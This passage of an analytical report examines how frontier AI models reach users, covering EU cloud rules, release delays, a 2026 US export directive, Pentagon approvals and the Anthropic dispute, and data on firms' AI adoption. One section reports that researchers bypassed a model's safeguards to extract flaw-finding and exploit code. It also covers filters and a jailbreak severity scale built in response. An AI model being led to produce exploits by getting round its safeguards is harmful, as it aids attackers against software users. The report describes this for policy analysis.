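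None of this will move workloads soon. The act was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, when European Parliament Research last updated *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Governments would have a year after the act entered into force to finish their risk assessments, and public bodies that had to change clouds would then have up to 12 months to do so. If the act entered into force at the start of 2028, for example, the last of these moves could come at the end of 2029. But the act could slow cloud adoption before then. Covington's lawyers expect some authorities to put off moving to the cloud until they know which level they need.

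Members of the European Parliament working on the act want it to help European technology companies compete globally, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Some critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Irion and Warso argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because of the public-order threshold. The foreign critics' concern seems better founded for defence and policing, and Irion and Warso's for ordinary office work, where an American cloud at level 1 could operate much as it does now.

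### How often Europe received models late

A sovereign or regional cloud can only offer a model that the developer has released in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how often developers held models back. It compares availability in the EU and the UK with that in the US for 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

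Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

These percentages give a minor model the same weight as a major one, so the researchers also checked who had to wait for the best model of the day. They identified it using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The UK never had to wait. The EU waited once, in 2024, when Anthropic opened Claude 3 Opus in its web app there 71 days later than in the US, but the API opened in the EU and the US at the same time. In the access-date formula, D was 71 days for an office that wanted the chat app and zero for a company that built its own software on the model.

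The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release. They seem to have counted a model twice if its developer held it back in both places, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. They searched public sources for the most likely main cause of each case and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mainly data protection law and its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video ran into more trouble than text models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and the remaining three fit neither group.

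Public sources are a weak basis for assigning causes, because much of what outsiders know about a delay comes from the company responsible. Blaming European regulators lets a developer put pressure on lawmakers and avoid admitting that it was short of chips. Other delays have several causes, and the company may mention only one. But the claim that regulation was the most common cause is much safer than the exact number. If a third of the 56 cases attributed to regulation really had another main cause, regulation would still account for about 37 of the 68, or 54%.

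The difference between the EU and the UK gives some further support. Their data protection laws are broadly the same, so the text of the law can't explain why the EU waited more often. The researchers point to harsher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Language support may also have contributed, since a British launch needs only English, but the nine non-regulatory cases are too few to account for a gap of about 15 releases.

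The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed AI releases. That is not very reassuring, because the act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, after the data ended. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports their warning that enforcement could still create barriers. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, describes a bill before the European Parliament that would make data rules more workable for AI, but also a review of copyright law that could make releases harder.

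Delays became rarer over the eight years, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies held back no publicly released model from either market. The researchers suggest that the companies had built up their legal departments and had more reason to sell widely, and that regulators had clarified the rules. Their count gives little information about individual channels, though. A model available somewhere in the EU counts as released, even if a Dutch bank can't use it because the bank's cloud has no European data zone.

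### The US government closes a channel

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation is. The evidence comes from a few weeks in June 2026.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and the order does not require a licence. The review may delay the release date, R, for everyone, but it does not add to any particular channel's delay. R need not change if the developer uses the review period to port the model to its partners' clouds.

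The government's next step was much more disruptive. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Fable reached AWS and Microsoft Foundry the same day, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. It also covered foreigners in the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed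 that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found they could identify the same flaws. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit demonstration. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming, and Fable passes those requests to Opus 4.8.

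On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft had only a promise that their access would follow "as quickly as possible". Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

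The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was milder. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the late-June preview to approved organisations, so most customers had to wait about two weeks for access. Nobody lost a model they were already using.

A sovereign cloud would not have kept Fable running in Europe, because the order depended on the user's nationality, regardless of where the servers and staff were. European ownership of the cloud would probably not have helped either. In an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, included re-export and transfers within a foreign country among the activities that no longer needed a licence. Those terms could cover a European company that hosted the weights itself. The EU's proposed levels protect a customer against orders to the cloud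 provider, but much less against an order to the developer.

### Releases to selected organisations

Developers also limit access on their own initiative. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, the first model of that class for general use (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

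The restriction delayed most companies' access to the model's general abilities by about two months, but the delay has no scheduled end for a security firm that needs its full hacking skills. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still open only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By then, the public and restricted models differed more in features than in version.

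An organisation's approval time, P(c), normally depends on its own departments. With a restricted model it also depends on the developer's decision and sometimes on a government's, and an applicant they turn down has no access date. An organisation's nationality can matter too. When some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners.

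GovAI's researchers noted several restricted releases in early 2026, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, but did not count them as delays to public releases. The absence of recorded delays therefore overstates the access that, for example, a European bank would have had if it wanted to test its defences with Mythos.

### Planning for a channel that can close

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after its predecessor, Fable 5. Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days, or 23%. The direct damage was probably modest, because customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5 and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available.

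The effect on later plans could be larger. A company that has seen a model disappear on a Friday evening has to allow for a repeat, even if the channel then works perfectly for years. One response is to keep a second model tested and ready. Let q be the chance of a closure in a given year, n its length in days, v the daily loss without a substitute and w the daily loss with one. The substitute is worth its yearly cost, K, if

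q × n × (v − w) > K.

Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a closure, q, at 20% and expects a closure to last 19 days. It would lose €50,000 a day without a substitute and €10,000 a day with one. The substitute then saves an average of 0.2 × 19 × 40,000 = €152,000 a year, so it is worth keeping if it costs €100,000 a year. If q is only 10%, the saving falls to €76,000 and the company is better off without the substitute. Buyers have very little evidence for estimating q, since the June order was the first of its kind.

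The daily loss, v, grows with depth of use. An office that asks a chatbot to improve its letters can write them unaided for three weeks. The supermarket chain in the Stanford interviews, which replaced its human buyer with an agent, would have trouble ordering stock. A cautious company may therefore adopt a new model at once but keep the old staff and procedures for longer, giving up part of the saving. A measure of adoption would not show this lost saving.

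The substitute also has to be unaffected by whatever closes the main channel. Buying Fable through three clouds gave no protection in June, because the order covered the model itself and so closed every channel at once. An OpenAI model would have stayed available, but might not if a future order covered all American frontier models. An open-weight model running on European machines would stay available in both cases, but it would perform worse.

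In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of AI users. Without such controls, an American engineering company with German and Indian staff might have to switch off a model for everyone, as Anthropic did. Collecting staff nationalities takes time and could raise problems under employment law.

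Little public evidence shows how many buyers have changed their plans. One manager at the accountancy firm BDO, quoted by InfoQ, was disappointed that Claude on Foundry had no European or British region, and thought Anthropic's troubles with the US government should have made Europe a higher priority. This suggests some customers noticed, but doesn't show that they bought anything different.

### The case for limits and what they cost

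The best argument for holding a model back is that defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker can use a newly discovered flaw within hours, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get thousands of organisations to install it. If defenders have the model two months earlier, they can repair many of the flaws that both sides would otherwise find with it at the same time. AI agents are also getting better at cybersecurity quickly. According to CEPS, their success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years.

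Government testing before release has a similar purpose. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before its launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a way around them within days. Anthropic says this workaround was harmless. Another might not be, and a government that could only make requests would struggle to stop it. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. It objected to the June order because, it said, the order met neither condition.

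Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't fully judge the order. But the finding that several weaker models could reproduce the results is specific, and other laboratories could check it for their own models. If it is right, attackers lost almost no capability when Fable was closed.

Any restriction on a model's release is useful for only a limited time. CEPS argues that restraint by closed developers works only until open-weight models catch up, because anyone can then run an equivalent without safeguards. If open-weight models are six months behind, a two-month head start for defenders can be very valuable, but a year-long restriction would, for its last six months, mainly keep the model from law-abiding users.

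Developers bear much of the cost of delayed releases. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that laboratories earn back a large part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If so, each week of delay removes a week from the most profitable period. Ball adds that investors are building data centres on the assumption that American AI companies can sell to the whole world, and would not spend $100 billion to serve a hundred approved customers. Developers lose less revenue if customers can use their older models in the meantime, as Anthropic's could in June.

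Clearer rules could make government limits less disruptive without weakening the protection, since a company can plan around a review that always takes 30 days. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a weapon and how easy it is to find. The June bypass would presumably score very low for added ability, since weaker models could do the same. But the Commerce Department would be free to ignore a scale drafted by companies.

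## Government and classified networks

The US government can stop a developer from selling a model, but it is also a large buyer of frontier models. Its staff may use a model at work only on a system an official has approved. For ordinary office work, agencies share most of the security review. Military data needs further checks, and secret data needs a separate network.

### Approval before use

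The reviewers mostly examine the cloud service that hosts the model. They check who can log in, how the provider encrypts data, how fast it fixes security flaws and whether it would notice an intruder. They don't test how well the model does the agency's work, so the agency has to test that itself.

FedRAMP, the shared civilian programme, certifies services at a Low, Moderate or High level, depending on how much harm a breach would do. Under the older route, a company first has to find an agency to sponsor it. An independent assessor then tests the service, checking several hundred security measures at the Moderate or High level, and the sponsor and FedRAMP's staff review the results. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a faster track called 20x, which requires no sponsor and replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks that the provider keeps running.

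After a cloud service is certified, a senior official at each agency must still sign an authorisation to operate before the agency can use it. The authorisation covers the agency's own system, including its data, users and connections, and the official answers for the risk. Under a 2022 law, agencies must presume that FedRAMP's assessment is adequate, so the official can rely on it for the cloud service and concentrate on what the agency adds.

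The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has its own scale of impact levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information, Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, Level 5 covers the most sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 covers data classified up to Secret. The department dropped Levels 1 and 3. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) assesses a cloud service and grants it a provisional authorisation for a particular level. The army, navy and other parts of the department can then rely on that authorisation when they authorise their own systems.

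DISA accepts a FedRAMP Moderate certification for Impact Level 2. For Levels 4 and 5, it reuses FedRAMP's evidence but adds military requirements, such as separation from the provider's non-government customers. Secret and top-secret clouds have their own data centres, staff with security clearances and no link to the public internet. Top-secret systems fall outside the impact levels, and intelligence agencies set most of the rules for them.

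| Approval | What reviewers check | Who decides | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP certification | Security of the cloud service | FedRAMP, and by the older route a sponsoring agency | Often a year or more by the older route, with weeks or a few months as the goal under 20x |
| Provisional authorisation | Extra military requirements for an impact level | DISA | Several months |
| Authorisation to operate | One agency's system, data and users | A senior official at that agency | Weeks if earlier reviews cover most of it, otherwise up to a year or more |
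| Secret or top-secret approval | Isolation of the network, staff clearances, handling of classified data | Defence or intelligence officials | Few published figures |

These times are rough, since they depend on the product and on how much evidence the provider already has. Model arrival dates are more reliable, and suggest that adding a model to an approved cloud is much faster than getting a new service approved. AWS's government cloud customers got Claude Fable 5.1 on the same day as its commercial customers. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds had it 35 days later. Microsoft's unclassified government cloud later took 62 days to get GPT-5.6, so a higher classification doesn't always mean a longer wait.

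### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Defense Department's website for using commercial chatbots on unclassified work. When the department launched it in December 2025 for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, it offered only Google's Gemini. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT and Grok were added almost nine months later, but Claude never was, because of the dispute described below.

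| Date | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Gemini | 0 |
| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI announces that it is bringing ChatGPT to the platform | 62 |
| 16 June 2026 | OpenAI expects ChatGPT to go live in early July | 189 |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok go live | 265 |

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) gives the February date, and Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026) gives the July target. The wait from announcement to use was 203 days. OpenAI missed its target by about eight weeks, although it had set the target only a few weeks ahead. A company that planned a project around the June estimate would have waited about four times as long as it expected.

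Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the wait to months of security testing. Vincent reports that both new products cleared Impact Level 5. Neither account separates the testing from engineering or contract work, so it is hard to say how much time a faster approval process would have saved. Grok arrived on the same day, which suggests that the department's schedule played a part, since two developers would be unlikely to finish together by chance.

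As with the commercial clouds, the 203 days mostly reflect the one-time work of opening the channel. Civilian agencies already had an open ChatGPT channel and got GPT-5.6 one day after its public release.

Staff also had Gemini throughout. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform had almost 1.7 million users by early July. That is at most 57% of the 3 million people the department wanted to reach, and if "users" means people who have logged in, it includes anyone who tried the site once. Even so, the absence of ChatGPT clearly didn't stop a very large number of people from trying a chatbot at work.

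### The function gap on military computers

The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil offers chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. The Pentagon promised more features "sequenced over time" but gave no dates.

An official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil still had no API access, and that they couldn't build agents or use the chatbot inside their office inbox (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official pays for Claude privately and claimed to get as much work done in 20 minutes at home as in four hours on government systems.

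This is one anonymous official's estimate, and nobody timed the work. The 12-fold difference between four hours and 20 minutes also reflects more than one change. The official used another model at home, on another computer, and presumably for other tasks, since sensitive government files should not leave government systems. The remark about agents may also be too broad. A navy photograph published with the same article shows a GenAI.mil team training sailors in Hawaii in July to build AI agents. The official may not have had access to that feature, or may have meant agents that can act in email and other office systems.

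The time lost to such a gap depends on how much of the job it affects. If the better tools would do eight hours of a 40-hour week's work 12 times as fast, those hours would shrink to 40 minutes, saving 18% of the week. If they sped up only one hour that much, the saving would be about 2%. The official didn't say how much of the work was affected, so the anecdote can't support an estimate for the whole department.

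Another, more enthusiastic official had told a team not to bring any work to the office that hadn't been through AI at least once. An order like that quickly raises the number of users, but it doesn't connect the chatbot to anyone's inbox, so much of the extra use may be pasting drafts into a chat window and copying the results back out.

### One supplier inside Maven

The military used frontier models on classified networks well before GenAI.mil existed. Claude was the first, available through a partnership that Anthropic formed in 2024 with AWS and the data company Palantir, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026).

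Claude's best-known use was in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine classified data, such as satellite images and drone footage, and to help officers identify and prioritise targets. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that Claude was embedded in Maven and remained a key part of the US campaign in Iran even after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute's merits. If that model had fallen behind its competitors, troops would have had to use an inferior one.

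The phrase "solely reliant" needs some qualification, because Microsoft's classified clouds had offered a second frontier model, GPT-5.2, since January. But the Pentagon still had no tested replacement for Claude in Maven, and a model in another cloud is of little use to an officer whose software calls a different one.

### The quarrel over permitted uses

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. These dates come from the court's opinion as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case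 Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk to national security. Hegseth's post also barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The formal notice followed in early March. Fortune (2026) called the move unprecedented. The government normally reserves the label for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

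The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should determine how the military fights, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation. Michael also argued that Anthropic could alter the model's weights and safeguards, and might cause the software to stop working when troops needed it. As evidence, Michael cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

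Anthropic replied that it has no back door or remote switch in the Pentagon's systems, and suggested that the department had misunderstood the episode. It argued that current AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It had also stated its limits openly in the contract, which a saboteur would not do.

Both sides have a point about control. Anthropic may be unable to switch off a copy that is already running, but a customer that wants newer models has to take whatever safeguards the developer has trained into them. The judges who ruled for the Pentagon relied on the second point, and wrote that the department couldn't use AI systems "trapped in amber". A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but the label went much further, because it also affected what other companies could buy.

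Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon to put its models on classified networks. Scientific American reports that OpenAI at first accepted the demand for unrestricted use but hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash. If the Pentagon agreed to those limits, it can't have objected to Anthropic's terms because it opposed every restriction in principle. How the limits were worded and who would enforce them may have mattered more.

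### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology industry association CCIA, explains the split.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views and that its actions were "based on a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

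The second law, from 2018, sends such cases directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who manipulates a product to deny its use, even with good intentions, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

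Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to counter hostile and deceptive acts, which don't include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts can both be right about the meaning of the laws, because the first law defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly than the second. The appeals court made the same point. But the courts disagree about why the government acted, and at most one of them can be right about that.

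On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary nearly unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former senior officials from both parties supported the request. They called the security rationale a pretext, noting that the department had announced the penalty on social media before it produced a formal justification. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. The September ruling still stood when that article was published on 20 November.

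### Seven months to replace a model

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which made the deadline 2 September.

| Date in 2026 | State of the migration | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | AI chief says that even starting will take more than a month | 11 |
| 8 June | Department is still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | 94 |
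| 26 August | Press reports put removal at 90% | 173 |
| 10 September | Michael also says about 90%, including all of Maven | 188 |
| 5 October | BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools | 213 |

The first three rows come from Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) and BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*. The BBC's report appears in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

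The department missed its deadline by about a month. It reached 90% within 173 days, and at that pace the last 10% would have taken about 19 more days, but it took about 40. The calculation is rough because none of these reports defines what the percentage counts, though one would expect a slow finish if teams left the most complicated systems until last.

If Michael is right that Maven, the most prominent system, had moved "months ago", it was not among the last to do so. The Pentagon was still testing replacements in June, so the move probably happened in June or July, three to five months after the order. Other classified work took longer. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that several sources told the BBC the military was using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not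 plug and play, and that removing one after integration is painful.

OpenAI's contract was ready within hours, so purchasing can't explain the months that followed. A team that replaces the model in a system like Maven has to rewrite the prompts, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. The team must check that the new model recognises the same objects in the same images and returns results in a format the rest of the software can use. Analysts then have to learn where the model tends to make mistakes. The classified network also needs enough computing capacity to run the new model, and an official has to approve the changed system.

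Michael said the change had gone very well, and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Michael was a party to the dispute, and if the ChatGPT versions were newer than the Claude version they replaced, the comparison may partly reflect the models' age. No published test compares how accurately the systems do Maven's work.

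The Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements, and so avoided the worst consequence of depending on one supplier. If Claude had become unavailable on 27 February, Maven's users would have had to do without a language model for months. Continuing to use Claude fits poorly with the Pentagon's claim that the risk was too urgent for advance notice, though cutting off the model in the middle of a military campaign could have been more dangerous than keeping it.

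### The price of a second supplier

The earlier formula for a substitute model, q × n × (v − w) > K, can show how much integration matters. If a customer has no substitute ready, the interruption, n, can last as long as it takes to build one.

Suppose the customer tests a second model six times a year, each test takes 20 staff-days, and a staff-day costs $1,000. The yearly cost, K, is then $120,000. If the second model prevents a loss of $40,000 a day and the interruption would last 19 days, as for Claude Fable 5 in June, it pays for itself only if q, the yearly chance of losing the main model, is above 16%. If replacing the main model would take 200 days, that threshold falls to 1.5%. All these figures except the 19 days are invented, but they show why a deeply integrated system can justify a second supplier even when a break with the first looks very unlikely.

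A signed contract with a second supplier does little to shorten the time needed to replace a model, because the substitute has to run on the same classified network, work inside the same software and have recent test results. The Pentagon now says it wants an architecture that doesn't depend on any one supplier. Having three developers on GenAI.mil is a good start for office work, where a user can open another chatbot. It doesn't show that anyone could replace the model inside Maven faster next time.

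Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one developer refuses its terms or falls behind. It helps much less if several developers object to the same use, or if good suppliers stay away because they fear the treatment Anthropic received. CCIA argues that the September ruling creates uncertainty for technology firms that want defence work. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all continued to supply the Pentagon so far, so any deterrent effect must be weak or slow.

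Switching models is also difficult for contractors. According to DW, Amodei said that companies could keep using Claude on projects unrelated to the Pentagon. A firm with 10,000 employees, 500 of them on military contracts, could then give only those 500 another model. But it would have to keep the two groups' software and shared files separate, and prove it if asked. Dropping Claude for everyone may be simpler, even though the other 9,500 employees would lose a tool they were allowed to use. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

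Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. That is hard to check, because its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times as high as a year earlier, and nobody knows how much higher it would have been without the designation. Some of the lost customers will have bought a competitor's model instead. Switching took them months of engineering work, but the dispute probably didn't reduce their use of AI for long.

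## How much of the delay channels explain

A new frontier model reaches most commercial clouds within days but can take more than five months to reach an air-gapped site. Such delays can explain slow adoption only if organisations without AI are waiting for a channel to open, and surveys suggest that few are.

### Why firms say they don't use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses about their sales, staffing and use of AI. From November 2025 to February 2026 it added more detailed questions about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), reports the results. About 18% of firms had used AI in at least one business function. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms are more likely to use AI. For example, if one firm with 210 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees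 each do not, adoption is 10% when every firm counts equally and 70% when firms are weighted by employment.

Bonney and colleagues had answers from about 117,000 businesses, a response rate of around 10%. The results could be biased if firms that answer government surveys use AI more or less than other firms. The share has since risen. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

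Surveys of executives give much higher figures than the Census. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that 69% of firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia used AI. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) attributes much of the gap to larger firms in the survey samples and to weighting by employment.

Whichever figure is right, most firms that use AI use it in limited ways. In the Census data, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of 15 business functions, most often sales and marketing. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A firm that writes its adverts with AI already has a deployment channel, so the lack of one is unlikely to be why it hasn't tried AI in purchasing, though it may need a stricter channel for payroll records.

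The bureau also asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months why they had none, and allowed them to give several reasons. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers from that state, which closely tracks the national results.

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of firms with no plans | Share of all firms in the state |
|---|---|---|
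| Not applicable to the business | 63% | 36% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% | 12% |
| Privacy or security | 22% | 12% |
| Cost | 7% | 4% |
| Lack of skilled workers | 6% | 3% |

The last column multiplies each share by 56.4%, the proportion of the state's firms with no plans to use AI according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Concern about privacy and security is the reason a better channel could most plausibly remove, for example by keeping a firm's records inside its own cloud account. If every firm that gave this reason adopted AI, adoption in the state would rise from 19% to about 31%. This estimate is generous because some of those firms also gave other reasons. British firms give similar reasons for not adopting AI. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* lists the lack of an identified need and limited skills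 as the most common.

The Census question has a serious gap, however, because the bureau asked for reasons only from firms that did not plan to use AI. It would not have asked a firm that expected its cloud to offer a suitable model in three months. Nationally, 17.9% of firms were already using AI and 21.6% expected to be using it within six months, so roughly 4% of all firms were planning to start, or more if some current users planned to stop. This group includes firms waiting for a budget or a new manager as well as those waiting for a channel. An answer of "not applicable" can also reflect a channel problem, because an owner who has only tried a free chatbot with no link to the firm's records may reasonably conclude that AI is no use to the business.

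Very small firms provide a clearer test because their channel delay and approval time are both close to zero. A plumber with three employees has no security department and can open an account with an AI developer in minutes. Yet only 23.3% of firms with one to four employees were using AI by early October 2026, compared with 40.7% of those with 250 or more, according to averages of the Census data in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Part of that gap arises because a firm with 1,000 employees is more likely to have at least one team that uses AI. Still, more than three-quarters of the smallest firms weren't using AI even though a channel was open to them.

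Firms' forecasts are another check, because adoption should fall short of them if channels often cause unexpected delays. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares predicted with actual use in the Census survey from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to their expectations. However, this comparison can only detect delays that firms didn't foresee. A bank that knows its security review takes a year will already have included that year in its forecast.

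### Regulated industries

Finance is far ahead in AI use despite its approvals and restricted channels, which suggests that these constraints do not set the pace of adoption. In early May 2026, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 19.8% of all firms and around 14% of retailers, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Much of the work in finance consists of reading, writing and calculating, which language models can do. Retailers can choose almost any channel, but much of their work consists of moving and selling goods.

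Regulation may still have slowed adoption in finance, because without it the figure might have been 45%. Professional services, which include law, accounting, consulting and engineering, are a better comparison than the national average, since their work is similar and many of their firms face lighter rules. In the Census data, about 30% of finance firms and 33% of professional services firms used AI at the end of 2025. In a survey of workers that Allen also cites, finance was slightly ahead, at 63% to 62%. If the two industries would otherwise have adopted AI equally, stricter rules kept perhaps three in every 100 finance firms from using it, or none at all. That assumption is very uncertain, because many law firms also have strict duties of confidentiality.

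The Census question also has only a yes or no answer, so a bank whose marketing team drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a bank where AI agents process loan applications. Many firms in the sector are small insurance agencies or financial advisers, whose approval process may be one conversation. Finance's lead is therefore good evidence that regulation does not stop firms from starting to use AI, but it is weak evidence about how soon a large bank can use it on client files.

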